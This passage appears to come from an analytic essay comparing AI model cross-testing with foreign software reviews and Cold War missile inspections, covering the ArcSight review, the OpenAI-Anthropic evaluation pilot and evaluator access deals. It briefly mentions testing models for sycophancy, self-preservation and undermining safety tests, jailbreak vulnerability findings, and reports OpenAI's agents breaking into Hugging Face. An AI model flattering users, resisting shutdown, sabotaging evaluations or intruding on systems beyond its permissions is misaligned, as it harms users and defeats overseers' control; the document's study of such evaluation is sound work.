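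Hewlett Packard Enterprise needed a certificate to sell ArcSight to Russian government bodies. Echelon, a testing company, reviewed the software in 2016 for FSTEC, a Russian defence agency. Russia said it needed to check foreign software for backdoors that a foreign intelligence service could use, a worry much like China's present suspicions about American AI models.

Former American intelligence officials and former ArcSight employees told Reuters that the review could have shown Russia how to attack an American network without triggering an alert. Echelon's president said he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but only after telling the software's maker and getting its permission. The maker could not easily have checked whether he had reported everything his staff found.

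Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that its staff had closely supervised the review at one of its research centres outside Russia, and that no code had left the building. Reuters found no hack that the review had made possible. The case shows that a company accepted the risk and that experts were alarmed, but not that Russia gained anything. A careful intelligence service would try to leave no evidence, so a successful operation might look the same from outside.

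Micro Focus, the British company that had by then bought ArcSight, said it would restrict such reviews by high-risk governments. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon's software suppliers to disclose whether they have let certain foreign governments examine their code.

Public release doesn't always end a tester's advantage. ArcSight had been on sale for years when the Russians examined its source code, and a customer who only runs a program may never find a flaw that is obvious in the code. Testers with white-box access to an AI model could likewise learn about weaknesses that stay hidden from ordinary users long after launch. Those weaknesses would be harder to spot than flaws in source code, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads a program.

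### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something similar as commercial rivals. In early summer 2025, each agreed to run its own internal safety tests on the other's models. The models were already on public sale, so neither company got advance notice of the other's next release. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that August.

The access was still somewhat better than a customer's. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) say they ran Anthropic's tests with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. They tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine safety tests.

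OpenAI (2025) published its findings on Anthropic's models on the same day, 27 August, and both companies reported weaknesses. The reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were fairly resistant to jailbreaks, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). Each company had known about the other's weaknesses for weeks at most before they became public.

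Neither company has publicly accused the other of misusing these tests, even though they were in a commercial dispute at the time. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarks and safety evaluations. It evidently considered testing less risky than everyday use, at least for a model already on sale.

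In early 2026 the two companies and their lawyers were working on a binding contract for further tests, according to The Information's September report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The contract would have let each company query the other's commercially available models and barred both from keeping the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that the plan excluded unreleased models. The tests would therefore have given less advance warning than Britain's AISI gets from many of its own.

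The reason the plan stalled is unknown. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had concluded the deal before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a second-hand account that the companies abandoned the deal.

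Ehsan guesses that lawyers may have worried about distillation and trade secrets. He guesses that legal liability may also have been a concern, because a company that released a model after a rival's written warning would be easier to sue. The plan's limits make the first two worries less convincing, since a company that wanted to copy a released model could collect its outputs as a customer, though this would break the terms of service. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also worried that cooperation between leading AI companies could break competition law. In September, after he called for the industry to coordinate its pace, paying subscribers filed an antitrust lawsuit.

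OpenAI later gave much deeper access to evaluators that don't compete with it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire see some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data and copies of models at different stages of training. Apollo will work with some unreleased models, and Goodfire will study models during training. OpenAI was evidently willing to show outsiders its secrets, but the only access it is known to have discussed with Anthropic was to products already on sale.

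### Where the comparison breaks down

Even if an inspector took home detailed notes on how a missile works, the inspector's country would need engineers, factories and years of testing to build one. But someone testing an AI model may take home its outputs, which can be used to train another model (distillation), or a list of software flaws that is ready to use. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that inspects a rival mainly learns how to fight it better, so the model may understate the risk when inspection also gives the visitor part of the capability itself. The risk would be much closer to that of a missile inspection if testers worked under supervision and took no records home.

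The comparison is also misleading in the other direction, because AI models are released to the public. Soviet missiles were not, so what an American inspector learned at a missile plant could stay secret for decades. An ordinary launch reveals an AI model's general abilities within weeks.

Missile inspectors also returned repeatedly under a scheme that ran for 13 years. Americans watched the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. If either side had abused its access, the other could have retaliated against the inspectors it was hosting. A single invitation to test one American model would give Chinese testers much less reason to behave well. A regular exchange might give them more reason, but each side would need new models that the other wanted to see, and China's developers already give many of theirs away.
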